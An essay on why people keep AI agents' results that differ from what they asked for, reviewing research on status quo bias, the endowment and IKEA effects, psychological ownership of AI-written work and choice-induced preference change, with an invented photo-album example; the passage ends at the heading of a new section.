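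Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained coders rate how much each study's default looked like a recommendation, how much it looked like the status quo, and how much easier it was to keep than to leave. Studies that scored higher on recommendation or status quo had larger effects. Ease made no detectable difference, but the researchers caution against concluding much from this because their ratings were rough and experimenters seldom vary how hard it is to leave a default. Governments sometimes do. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box with a notarized statement for people who didn't want to be organ donors. Even after accounting for all these ratings, about 92% of the variation in effects reflected differences between studies.

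**Inertia.** The marketing researcher David Gal argues that inertia can explain the results without assuming that people overweight losses. Someone with no clear preference between two options has no reason to act, so they stay where they are. This fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's observation that the bias was weaker where people had stronger preferences, though we would expect that from loss aversion too. Passivity alone can't explain the questionnaire results, because students had to tick a box whether they stayed or left. It could explain much of what happens with real defaults and with finished work from an agent, where keeping the result means doing nothing.

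**Query theory** holds that people ask themselves questions one after another, and that answering the early ones makes answers to the later ones harder to think of. They usually begin with reasons for keeping what is in place. Ana would start with what she likes about albums by place, and would then think of fewer reasons for albums by person. Unlike the other accounts, query theory predicts that the advantage of the existing albums should shrink if she lists the merits of albums by person first, even though the effort of switching, the possible losses and the source of the albums are unchanged. Jachimowicz and colleagues borrow their division of default effects into endorsement, ease and endowment from Isaac Dinner and co-workers, who found that changing the order of people's questions weakened a default.

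None of these accounts explains every result, and more than one could be right. The difference between the budget and car results favours advice and imagined costs over loss aversion, but the two questionnaire items differ in many ways. The accounts also suggest different designs for an agent. A developer worried about switching costs would make a second attempt easy, while one worried about implied advice would have the agent admit that sorting by place was a guess. If query theory is right, it would help for the agent to ask Ana what she had in mind before showing her the albums.

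### A rule for keeping or changing

The evidence suggests a simple rule for a principal who has noticed a departure. They keep the delivered result when

value of intended result − value of delivered result < cost of change + advantage of being in place

In an invented example, Ana values albums by person at 100 and the existing albums, which are by place, at 80. Explaining what she meant and checking the new albums would take effort equivalent to 12, and the existing albums have an advantage of 10 from already being in place. Changing them would gain her 20, which is less than 12 + 10 = 22, so she keeps them. Without that advantage, she would compare 20 with 12 and have the albums corrected, which would leave her 8 better off.

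With these numbers, the advantage changes the outcome only if the difference in value is between 12 and 22. Below 12, Ana wouldn't correct the misreading even without the bias, and above 22 she would correct it despite the bias. Making the correction easier can also overcome the advantage. If one sentence to the agent reduced the effort to 5, she would compare 20 with 15 and ask for the change.

One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions gives a rough idea of how large the advantage might be. Some students, acting as heads of a consulting firm, named the rent increase they would accept to move from an older building to a newer, more convenient one. Others started in the newer building and named the rent cut they would need to move to the older one. In both cases, the new landlord would pay the moving costs. Students who would have to move into the newer building valued its advantage over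 the older one at 10.1% of its rent, while those already there valued it at 22.4%. Samuelson and Zeckhauser took the midpoint, about 16%, as the true value of the move and calculated that staying put was worth 38% of that value.

The same share of Ana's 20 would be about 8, which gives 12 + 8 = 20. Without rounding, the total is 19.6, just under 20, so she would only just ask for the correction. The calculation shows that a small change in the advantage can reverse the outcome, but answers about hypothetical offices are not a sound way to estimate how much Ana values photographs.

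The explanations also differ on whether the advantage changes how much Ana values the albums the agent made. If she is simply reluctant to disturb what exists, she still ranks albums by person higher, and keeping the albums by place is tolerance. If she takes the agent's choice as good advice, or thinks of its merits first, her valuation of albums by place may rise from 80 to 90, and she keeps them in that case too. If it rose past 100, keeping them would be adoption.

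### When the person has already asked for something else

In most of this research, the status quo exists before the person has expressed any wish. The great-uncle's heir never asked for municipal bonds, but Ana did ask for something, and she may judge the result against the albums she pictured. Loss aversion would then push her towards correction, because the missing album for her grandmother would count as a loss. She may also give the agent's choice less weight as advice if it looks like a misunderstanding. If Ana remembers her request clearly, the result could gain almost no advantage from already being in place, or even be at a disadvantage.

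The questionnaire results suggest that an option gains more from already being in place when people's preferences are weak, and people are often undecided about the details they leave to an agent. Sorting "by person" was obvious enough to Ana that she might well still want it. If she had only a vague idea of how to arrange the albums within each year, she would probably keep whatever order she found in the folder.

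People can give up even a definite position of their own when an AI disagrees. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant, 81 people worked through 648 cases. They almost never changed their diagnosis when the AI confirmed it, and changed it far more often when the AI disagreed. But a diagnosis is right or wrong, and the AI's may be more accurate than the person's. Ana has less reason to defer to an AI about what she meant by "so that I can find things", because it can't be a better judge of that than she is.

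Experiments with AI drafts are closer to her situation. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers received an AI-written paragraph on a proposition and were told to edit it until it reflected their own opinion. They made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers had expected, so the researchers changed their planned analysis to record only whether a writer had edited at all. This looks like a strong preference for the text already in place, but it could equally mean that the paragraphs were good, since nobody had deliberately made the model misstate a writer's opinion.

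*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) is similarly ambiguous. Authors who didn't know where an abstract came from changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, while those with doctorates edited the AI-written ones more. Both kinds of abstract were already in place when the editing began, so the difference must come from the texts or the editors.

Translators who edit machine output risk accepting flawed text or changing it only lightly, although repairing a poor draft can take more effort than translating from scratch, according to earlier work reviewed in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026). For the keep-or-change rule, this means that the effort of changing a result can grow with the misreading. Ana's agent can re-sort a folder however wrong the first attempt was, but someone with a forty-page report built around the wrong question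 may face so much rewriting that they keep it, even though they value it far less than the report they meant to get.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest measurement of how the effort of correcting errors affects people's checking. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. A random half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the rest also had to enter the right one. Having to enter corrections made people less likely to reject a figure, and they let more errors through.

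*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. But the extra work also discouraged people from changing figures that were already right. Overall accuracy was no lower with the extra work (68% against 66% before adjustment, and no different once the researchers adjusted for who took part). Discouraging Ana from making changes would not have this benefit, because the albums do differ from what she meant.

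*Bias in the Loop* also found that people with a more favourable view of AI let more errors pass, as one would expect if they took the suggestions as advice. Three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people more suspicious afterwards, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. Since every participant began with a suggestion on the screen, the experiment measures the effect of the effort needed to change it but can't isolate the advantage of already being in place.

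None of these experiments tests a misread request. Beck and colleagues planted errors of fact, and the people checking them had never asked for anything. To measure the advantage for an agent's work, an experiment would need participants who had all asked for the same thing. Some would receive a result that departed from the request. Others would choose between that result and the intended one, with neither already in place and both requiring equal effort to accept. If a larger share of the first group kept the incorrect result than the second group chose it, the difference would be the advantage of already being in place. A clear memory of the request might well eliminate that advantage.

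## Does owning the result, or having helped to make it, raise its value?

In the invented example, Ana valued the albums she had in mind at 100 and the albums the agent made at 80. Two effects could raise the 80 even if the albums stay the same. The endowment effect may apply because the albums now belong to her. If she spent the evening directing the agent, she also helped to make them, and people tend to put a high value on things they made themselves. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect, after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture.

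### Twenty-two mugs

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) ran the best-known experiments on the endowment effect, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In the first, they gave a coffee mug to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University and let the owners sell to the rest. They assigned the mugs by seat, so owners and non-owners should have liked them equally on average, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds, the students made an average of about two trades per round.

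The students probably weren't confused about the rules. They had already traded tokens, which the experimenter would redeem for money, under the same rules. Theory predicted 33 token trades over three rounds, and the students made 33. They also didn't trade more mugs as the rounds went on.

In a later version with 59 students, a random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by bluffing. The median owner wanted $5.75 for a mug, and the median buyer would pay $2.25.

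Owners had just received a free mug while buyers had to spend their own money, which could explain part of the gap. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler therefore divided 77 students into owners, buyers and "choosers". Choosers had no mug and said, for each of a series of prices, whether they would rather receive a mug or that much cash. They faced the same decision as owners, since both would go home with either a mug or the money. Yet the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Most of the gap therefore came from owners' reluctance to part with a mug, and very little from buyers' reluctance to spend.

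Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explain this by loss aversion. A competing explanation is the mere ownership effect, in which people like a thing better simply because it is theirs. An experimenter can separate the two by asking someone who already owns a mug to bid for a second, identical one. The owner isn't giving up a mug, so loss aversion predicts a low bid, like any other buyer's, while mere ownership predicts a high one. In such experiments, owners have bid about as much as sellers ask, which favours mere ownership.

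### Better instructions and more practice

Charles Plott, who proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the gap came from the way experimenters ask for prices. People who hear "name your selling price" may start to haggle out of habit, even when it can't help them. In 2005, they reproduced the gap with ordinary instructions, then trained participants in how the random price worked, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. Under these conditions, the gap for mugs disappeared.

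The token markets don't fully answer this objection. Each token has a stated value, so a student can trade it correctly without working out what it is worth, and people may fall back on haggling habits only when they are unsure of a value. Still, misunderstanding can't explain everything. When Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the procedure in 2011, they also found no gap for mugs, but owners of lotteries still asked more than buyers would pay.

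John List tested the effect of trading experience rather than instructions. At a sports card fair, he gave people one of two souvenirs at random and then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. He reported in 2003 that about 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with about 23% of ordinary visitors. Visitors who frequently traded behaved much like the dealers.

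The two findings don't contradict each other, because List's dealers had years of practice while the students with mugs had only four or five rounds. Dealers may also think of a souvenir as stock, and Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell.

The gap appears readily when people get ordinary instructions, and careful training or long experience can shrink or remove it. Researchers disagree about whether untrained people's answers reveal a preference or a mistake. This disagreement matters less for predicting what principals do than for economic theory, because nobody trains principals before they decide whether to keep a piece of work.

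### Is a corrected result a loss?

Asking for a correction differs from selling a mug. Ana would swap one arrangement of her photo files for another, and she needn't give up the first, because the agent can build albums by person and leave the albums by place where they are. Keeping both versions should remove the endowment effect if loss aversion causes it. If mere ownership causes it, Ana will still think a little better of the albums by place because they are hers.

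Experience should also matter. A programmer who has an agent rewrite the same function five times in a morning is much like List's dealers, and will probably throw away a sixth version without regret. A consultant who commissions a report for a client sees it much as a dealer sees stock, as something to pass on. The endowment effect should be strongest for personal work that someone commissions once, such as a family album or a wedding speech.

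All of this assumes people feel that an agent's work is theirs. Legally owning it doesn't guarantee that feeling, which seems to depend a good deal on who did the work.

### Boxes, cranes and Lego

The evidence that people value their own work more comes mainly from *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012). In each of its four experiments, people made something simple and then bid real money to keep it.

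| What people made | Average bid by those who finished it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Storage box | $0.78 | $0.48, from people who received the box assembled |
| Origami frog or crane | $0.23 | $0.05, from other people for the same pieces |
| Small Lego set | $0.84 | $0.42, from the same builders for a partner's set |
| Storage box | $1.46 | $0.59, from people who had to stop two steps early |

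The first experiment used 52 students and a plain black IKEA box. The builders couldn't customize the box, so they weren't paying extra for something that suited their taste.

In the origami experiment, with 106 people, outsiders thought the beginners' frogs and cranes were nearly worthless, but would pay $0.27 for pieces by experienced folders. The beginners bid about that much for their own work. They may not have realised that others saw it differently. When Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold a crane, the students bid $0.19 on average and expected a typical student to bid $0.21.

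In the Lego experiment, 118 people worked in pairs. Some built a set of 10 to 12 pieces, some built one and took it apart again, and some received one already built. Everyone then bid on their own set and their partner's. Those who built a set and left it intact bid twice as much for their own as for their partner's. Neither of the other groups bid significantly more for their own. Those who had taken theirs apart bid $0.43 for it and $0.29 for their partner's, and those who received a finished set bid $0.32 and $0.26, so calling a set "yours" did little by itself to raise bids.

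The last experiment used the boxes again, with 39 people. Bids were much lower for half-finished boxes than for finished ones, even though the makers had all the parts and could easily have finished them.

Norton and colleagues conclude that effort raises the value of a thing only if the person completes it. They rule out simple ownership and handling as explanations, because people who built a Lego set and then took it apart had spent longer with it than people who only built it, yet bid less for it. But a pile of Lego pieces is a different product from a Lego helicopter, and a box with two assembly steps left is different from a finished one. The lower bids might simply reflect these differences. The role of completion is therefore less certain than the basic effect.

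Even the basic effect is hard to estimate precisely from these experiments. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between builders and non-builders in the first experiment, but with 52 people the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 1. Builders' bids for the same kind of box also nearly doubled between the first experiment and the last. In 2018, Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood found the effect again in children. It emerged at about age five, and among five- and six-year-olds it didn't depend on the amount of effort, which counts against explanations based on effort.

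Delegating a task removes this labour. Ana didn't move the 4,000 photographs herself, so we shouldn't expect her to value the albums the way people value a box they built. She did write the request, though, and people who steer an agent closely do more than that.

### Who feels that AI-written work is theirs?

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whoever legally owns it. Joshi and Vogel (2024) measured how it changes with prompt length in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*. They asked 31 people to produce four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. Participants wrote one story themselves and used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the other three, with a required prompt length each time. After each story they answered questions about ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection, and the researchers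 averaged the answers into one score.

| What the participant wrote | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental demand (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 4.10 |

The longest prompts restored about three fifths of the sense of ownership that people lost when their prompts were only three words long. In a second experiment with 34 people, Joshi and Vogel found that even longer prompts did not increase it further. Ownership scores stayed between 4.5 and 4.7 even when the prompt was longer than the story, compared with 6.19 for stories that people wrote alone.

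The last two rows of the table are the most informative. People who wrote a 150-word prompt found it about as demanding as writing the story and took almost as long (8.4 minutes against 9.5), yet they felt the result was much less their own. Effort alone can't explain this difference, but the difference does fit the idea that people have to finish the work themselves to feel that it is theirs, since the model always wrote the final text from the prompt.

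A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), made short prompts tiresome to send. Participants could submit a prompt of 150 words normally, but for a shorter one they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or drag a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership under both schemes. Their median ownership rating, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 28 with an ordinary button to 41 with the hold-down button and 47.5 with the slider.

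Ownership was only weakly correlated with prompt length this time (0.28), and more strongly with mental demand (0.50). One participant said the slider gave them a "slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". Dragging a slider adds nothing to a story, so this comes close to an IKEA effect from effort alone. But other explanations are possible, because the participants also wrote more, and because everyone used the ordinary button first and might have warmed to the task by the time they used the slider.

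A second group of 30 people also saw AI suggestions for expanding their prompts. With the delay or the slider, they wrote prompts of about 150 words, over 100 more than people without suggestions, but didn't feel significantly more ownership. If that holds up, a principal who approves a long specification drafted by the agent will feel less ownership of the result than if they had thought the specification out themselves.

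*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in programming. In the study, 55 computer science students completed three short exercises in C, some with ChatGPT and others with a web search that excluded AI. Students with ChatGPT called 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% for the others. These answers are partly factual, since a student who got half their code from ChatGPT would be right to answer 50%. But the ChatGPT group also scored lower on a scale of felt ownership, at 2.9 out of 5 compared with 4.3.

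The students with ChatGPT varied widely in how much of the code they claimed as their own (standard deviation 39 percentage points), perhaps because they used ChatGPT in two ways. Fifteen pasted in the instructions and accepted the answer, while fourteen wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues noticed this pattern only during the study and didn't compare ownership between the two groups. That would have been roughly a comparison of one-line delegation with real involvement, although students who chose to write their own code may have differed in other ways too.

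### One line or an hour of steering

Suppose one principal sends an agent a single sentence and another spends an hour answering its questions, commenting on drafts and changing direction. The second should get a result closer to what they meant and, judging by the evidence about prompts, feel more strongly that it is theirs. If people are reluctant to reject what feels like their own work, then being more involved removes some faults but makes the remaining ones harder to reject.

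The rule for keeping or changing a result shows how this could happen. We can ignore the advantage a result has from already being in place, and assume that a re-sort takes Ana effort equivalent to 12.

| | One line | An hour of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the intended albums | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the delivered albums, on their merits | 80 | 86 |
| Gain from correcting them | 20 | 14 |
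| Effort of correcting them | 12 | 12 |
| Attachment from having worked on them | 0 | 4 |
| Decision | Correct (20 > 12) | Keep (14 < 16) |

With these invented numbers, an hour of steering produces better albums, but Ana keeps a fault that she would have corrected if she had felt no attachment. Correcting it would have left her with 88 (albums worth 100, less 12 for the effort), and she settles for 86. She keeps a fault because of attachment only when the gain from correcting it, less the effort, is smaller than the attachment itself, so she can't lose much on any single fault. Someone who steers a large project could still lose a little on many faults.

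It may not be a loss. If Ana will enjoy the albums more because she worked on them, the 4 is a real benefit and keeping them is sensible. This reasoning doesn't apply to a report that other people will read. Like the outsiders who bid five cents for a beginner's crane, those readers didn't help make it, and the principal who steered it may wrongly expect them to share the attachment.

Researchers have tested only the earlier steps in this chain. Several experiments show that people feel less ownership of work when AI produces it, and Joshi and Vogel show that longer or more laborious prompts restore some of that feeling, at least for very short stories. Nobody in those experiments had to decide whether to reject a fault. In the 2024 experiments, participants could generate each story only once before moving on, so they couldn't correct it. Exchanging messages with an agent for an hour is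 also very different from writing one long prompt.

The experiment in *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what people keep. Its 46 participants read two opposing articles, highlighted passages and wrote an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. The AI drew only on the passages they had highlighted for 24 participants, and on the full articles for the other 22. Everyone knew which arrangement applied to them.

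People whose highlights fed the AI put in more work beforehand than the other group. They made about 23 highlights on average, against 7, and read for nine and a half minutes, against six and a half. Yet they rated their ownership of the essay lower, at 3.7 out of 7 against 4.8, which is the opposite of what we would expect if work creates attachment. They also accepted 49% of the suggested passages, against 31%, and unchanged AI text made up 92% of their essays, against 71%.

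Qin and colleagues think highlighting had become a way to give the AI material and no longer helped people understand what they read. People didn't find the extra reading more demanding, so the result is compatible with the view that ownership comes from mental effort. It also seems natural to feel little ownership of an essay that is 92% AI text, so the low scores may result from accepting so much of it.

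Either way, people in this experiment kept more of the AI's text while feeling less attached to it, so acceptance doesn't simply rise with attachment. They may have trusted suggestions built from their own selections, or felt that they had done their part by choosing the passages. But the experiment didn't plant any errors, and the share of accepted AI words that people later revised didn't differ significantly between the groups. It measured how much AI text people used rather than how willing they were to tolerate a mistake.

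Involvement could also make faults easier to reject. If Ana steered the agent for an hour, she would have to decide where group portraits go and would see what the agent had done with them, so she would know both her wishes and the albums better. In the programming experiment by Bergh and colleagues, students with ChatGPT were less involved in their work, and immediately after the session 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, against 85% of the others. A principal who sends a one-line request may feel free to reject the result but not know it well enough to find anything wrong with it.

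How people steer an agent probably matters too. Someone who repeatedly presses "approve" builds up a record of having agreed and may come to feel responsible for the result without having changed anything, whereas sending drafts back is practice in rejecting them. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Lehmann and co-workers in which writers felt more ownership of AI suggestions they accepted by hand than of those the system inserted automatically. Agents that ask for approval at every step might raise attachment in the same way.

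If Norton and colleagues are right about completion, the best time to show Ana a doubtful choice is before the work is finished. If an agent stopped after sorting 200 photographs to ask whether they looked right, the partial sort would be something like the box with two steps missing, which people valued at less than half the price of a finished one. Ana would find it easier to object because she would value the unfinished sort less and because redoing it would take less effort.

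## Do people come to want what they were given?

Ana can keep the albums by place, and even grow attached to them, while still thinking that albums by person would have been better. To count as adoption, the value she puts on the albums by place would have to rise from 80, an invented figure, to more than the 100 she puts on the albums she meant. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether making a decision can change the preference behind it. For about fifty years, most of them used a method that could show a change even if there was none.

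### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. People first rate how much they like each item in a set, such as records or posters. The experimenter then asks each person to choose between two items they rated about equally. When the person rates everything again, the chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down.

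The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they did conflicts with what they think. Someone who gave up a record they liked can relieve the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good. According to self-perception theory, no discomfort is needed, because people infer their own tastes from their behaviour, as they would a stranger's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo and concludes that she must like it, although she may have bought it only because she was in a hurry.

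By either account, deciding to keep the albums by place would give Ana a reason to think better of them.

### How noise produces the same result

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's liking had changed. Ratings are rough, and the same person may give a record a 6 now and a 7 an hour later. So when someone rates two records equally, their choice between them gives information about which one they liked better all along.

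For example, suppose how much people like each record never changes, and their liking is spread evenly along a ten-point scale. Each rating is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. A record rated 7 is then equally likely to have a true value of 6, 7 or 8. The experimenter picks two records rated 7, and the person takes the one they truly like better, or either one if they like both equally.

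| True liking of the two records | Chance | Chosen record, average second rating | Rejected record, average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 1 in 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 and 7 | 1 in 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 and 8 | 1 in 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 and 7 | 2 in 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 in 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 and 8 | 2 in 9 | 8 | 6 |
| All pairs | | 7.44 | 6.56 |

On average, the chosen record's rating rises from 7 to 7.44 and the rejected one's falls from 7 to 6.56. That gap of 0.89 points looks like Brehm's finding, but it comes entirely from differences that happened not to show in the first ratings.

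Researchers had usually compared such hard choices with easy ones, between a record the person liked and one they didn't. Dissonance theory predicts that ratings will move less after an easy choice, because nobody minds giving up a record they dislike. But noise in the ratings would alone produce the same result. If the first ratings were 8 and 4, the person always takes the 8, so the choice adds no new information about their preferences, and the second ratings average 8 and 4 again.

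Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed this by simulating an experiment 10,000 times, with ten participants and 80 items in each run and everyone's preferences fixed. The ratings moved apart after hard choices and barely moved after easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later found that Chen and Risen's general proof is wrong as stated, though partly recoverable. The error doesn't affect cases like the one in the table.

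### What remains after the correction

Chen and Risen proposed a control condition in which people rate the items twice before choosing. In the example, this order produces the same gap of 0.89, even though the choice comes too late to affect the ratings. Any additional gap in the usual order is an effect of choosing. Their first study found no additional gap. A second study, which made the choice more meaningful to participants, found one of borderline significance (p = 0.06).

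Tali Sharot and co-workers instead designed a choice that revealed nothing about people's tastes. They told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on the screen for two thousandths of a second and asked them to pick one, but the screen showed only nonsense strings of letters. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had picked.

Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the problem properly and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiments. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence of publication bias. So the effect seems to be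 real, but perhaps two thirds as large as psychologists had believed.

How long this change in preference lasts is less clear. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they had chosen three years earlier. Izuma and Murayama doubt that the control condition worked over that long a period, because people made the control choices three years after the others and may have chosen more or less carefully by then.

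Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no effect of earlier choices on later ones when people chose between lotteries for real money. They first offered each person a target lottery alongside another that was plainly worse or plainly better, so people took or refused the target for reasons unrelated to taste. Then they offered the target alongside a third lottery, with a real trade-off between the two. Each person did this with eight targets. Among the 586 people who never picked a plainly worse lottery, those who had taken the targets earlier later picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had refused them picked them 6.02 times.

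This result counts against the idea that people come to like whatever they took before. It is weaker evidence about dissonance, since nobody regrets turning down a lottery that pays less, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic treat choices with trade-offs as a separate question. People could also see the odds and prizes of every lottery, so they had little need to infer their preferences from past behaviour, whereas someone deciding how to arrange photographs has no such figures.

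In the free-choice experiments, people chose between things they already liked about equally. An effect of 0.40 standard deviations could decide a choice that close, but it probably wouldn't raise albums by place from 80 to over 100. So adoption, like the advantage of already being in place, should matter most for details Ana hardly cared about.

### When the agent has done the choosing

The agent, not Ana, chose albums by place. In Sharot's experiment, people's ratings did not change when a computer picked the destination for them. According to PsyPost, the change that lasted three years also appeared only when people had made the original choice themselves. Merely receiving a result probably doesn't change what people want in this way.

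But Ana does make a choice of her own if she notices how the albums are sorted and decides whether to send them back. Keeping them means giving up the albums she meant, a trade-off that should cause dissonance. Tolerance could then turn into adoption if she keeps the albums because another round is too much trouble, and later justifies the decision to herself by dwelling on how nice it is to have the whole summer in Porto in one place. This is only a plausible extension of these experiments, since none of them tested a decision to keep or return something that another party had chosen.

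People who don't notice that a result departs from their request never decide to accept the departure, so they have no decision to justify. They might still come to think that the result was their idea. Sharot's participants believed they had made a choice when they hadn't. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes people defending their choice of a jam that experimenters had secretly switched.

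### Prints that could still be exchanged

Whether Ana can still change her mind may also affect how she comes to feel about the albums. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught photography to Harvard students, who each took twelve meaningful pictures, printed two in a darkroom, and then had to give up one of the prints. The experimenter told some students that this print would be sent to England right away. She told others that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and promised to phone them before posting the one they had given up.

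A few days later, students who couldn't swap prints had grown to prefer the one they kept by a larger margin than students who could (p = 0.03), though the comparison involved only 25 students. About a week later, after the chance to swap had passed, the difference remained but was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected the option to swap to make no difference.

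Students who knew their decision was final might have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second study. Students chose one of two art posters and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, while those who could exchange it did not. This comparison was also small, with 29 students, and only just significant.

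Chen and Risen's objection is weaker here. Who could exchange the poster was random, so noise should push the ratings apart equally in both groups. Izuma and Murayama accept that differences between randomly assigned groups may be valid for this reason, but they warn that some experimental conditions could change the amount of noise.

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people first try to change what they don't like and look for its good side only when they can't. According to Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, being able to reverse a decision draws attention to the features that make people less satisfied with it. People don't anticipate this. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster study to 89 others, 66% said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges.

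Much of what agents produce is easy to reverse. Ana can ask for a re-sort any evening, so she may keep comparing the albums with the ones she had in mind and be slow to come to want them. If the agent had instead printed a bound album and posted it to her grandmother, Ana would have more reason to see its merits. By this logic, people should come to want a sent email or a submitted application more readily than a draft. The misreadings that are hardest to correct would also be the ones people are most likely to decide they wanted.

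That prediction depends on people remembering that they can change the result. The experimenter told the photography students that they could swap and promised them a phone call, whereas Ana may never think about re-sorting again once she closes the window. People may also treat a result as final when changing it is possible but impractical, for example when checking a new version of a long report would take a week.

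### Twelve people and the agents that spoke for them

Unlike a print or poster, an AI agent can answer questions on a person's behalf. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) observed people reacting to an AI's version of their own views. Twelve people in the UK helped design agents to represent them on home energy, a subject on which few people have settled opinions. Each completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of that person.

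In interviews lasting about an hour, participants corrected and added to these descriptions. One wanted the agent to know that she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows. Participants then gave their own answers to three scenarios and compared them with the agent's. When the answers differed substantially, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and ran the test again.

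Later, Fell put five new scenarios to the participants and, separately, to their agents. In the same survey, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. None of the participants had seen their agent's answers to the new scenarios.

The agents' answers only partly matched those of their principals. Some agents took the same side as their principal every time, while at least one almost never did. An agent and its principal held strong opposing views only once, but milder disagreement was common. People sometimes chose a neutral answer, but the agents never did, and they expressed strong views more often than people.

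One scenario was a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour. The people who objected worried about needing the car, perhaps urgently. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, and the agents wrote mostly about the benefits for the grid.

The agents also resembled each other more than the people did. They matched the people they represented best on questions where most people agreed, where a personal description matters least. No participant could have noticed this, because each saw only their own agent.

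In the interviews, several participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, and four called it "better". Occasionally, a participant revised their view. One man had opposed automated control of his appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realised his objection was to control by an outside company, and said he would rather manage his energy use himself with smart controls.

Another participant had discussed a social tariff, a cheaper energy price for households that struggle with their bills. They wanted the price to vary by time of day, partly because this might discourage people from watching television all day. Their agent pointed out how hard it can be for such households to use power at other times. The participant agreed and said the agent had captured everything they would want. Fell suspects some participants liked such answers because the answers made them look more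 considerate.

Fell identifies three ways for a person and an agent to reach agreement: the agent's answers can move towards the person's, the person can accept or move towards the agent's position, or both can happen. All three end in matching answers and a satisfied participant, so although the ten who strongly agreed were happy with the match, we can't tell how much of it came from better descriptions and how much from people changing their minds.

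Fell warns that the study is too small and qualitative to estimate how common any of this is, and he doesn't count how many participants revised a view. He also says the later survey isn't a stable standard for scoring the agents, because people's views on unfamiliar subjects vary with the context. One participant opposed social tariffs in the interview, and Fell added this to the agent's description. In the survey, the agent opposed a proposal involving a social tariff, but by then the participant was neutral. This counts as a disagreement even though the agent had kept to what the participant said earlier.

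Participants may have been satisfied for other reasons too. The tests they saw usually ended well, because Fell adjusted the description when they didn't. People also tend to take general statements for personal ones, as they do with horoscopes, and seeing their own corrections in the description may have strengthened this. Fell suggests that the IKEA effect may have contributed, but he didn't test it.

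The agents also only gave opinions, so agreeing with them had no practical consequences. Most people would probably take longer to decide that they had wanted a result they had to live with, such as a new tariff or a half-charged car.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

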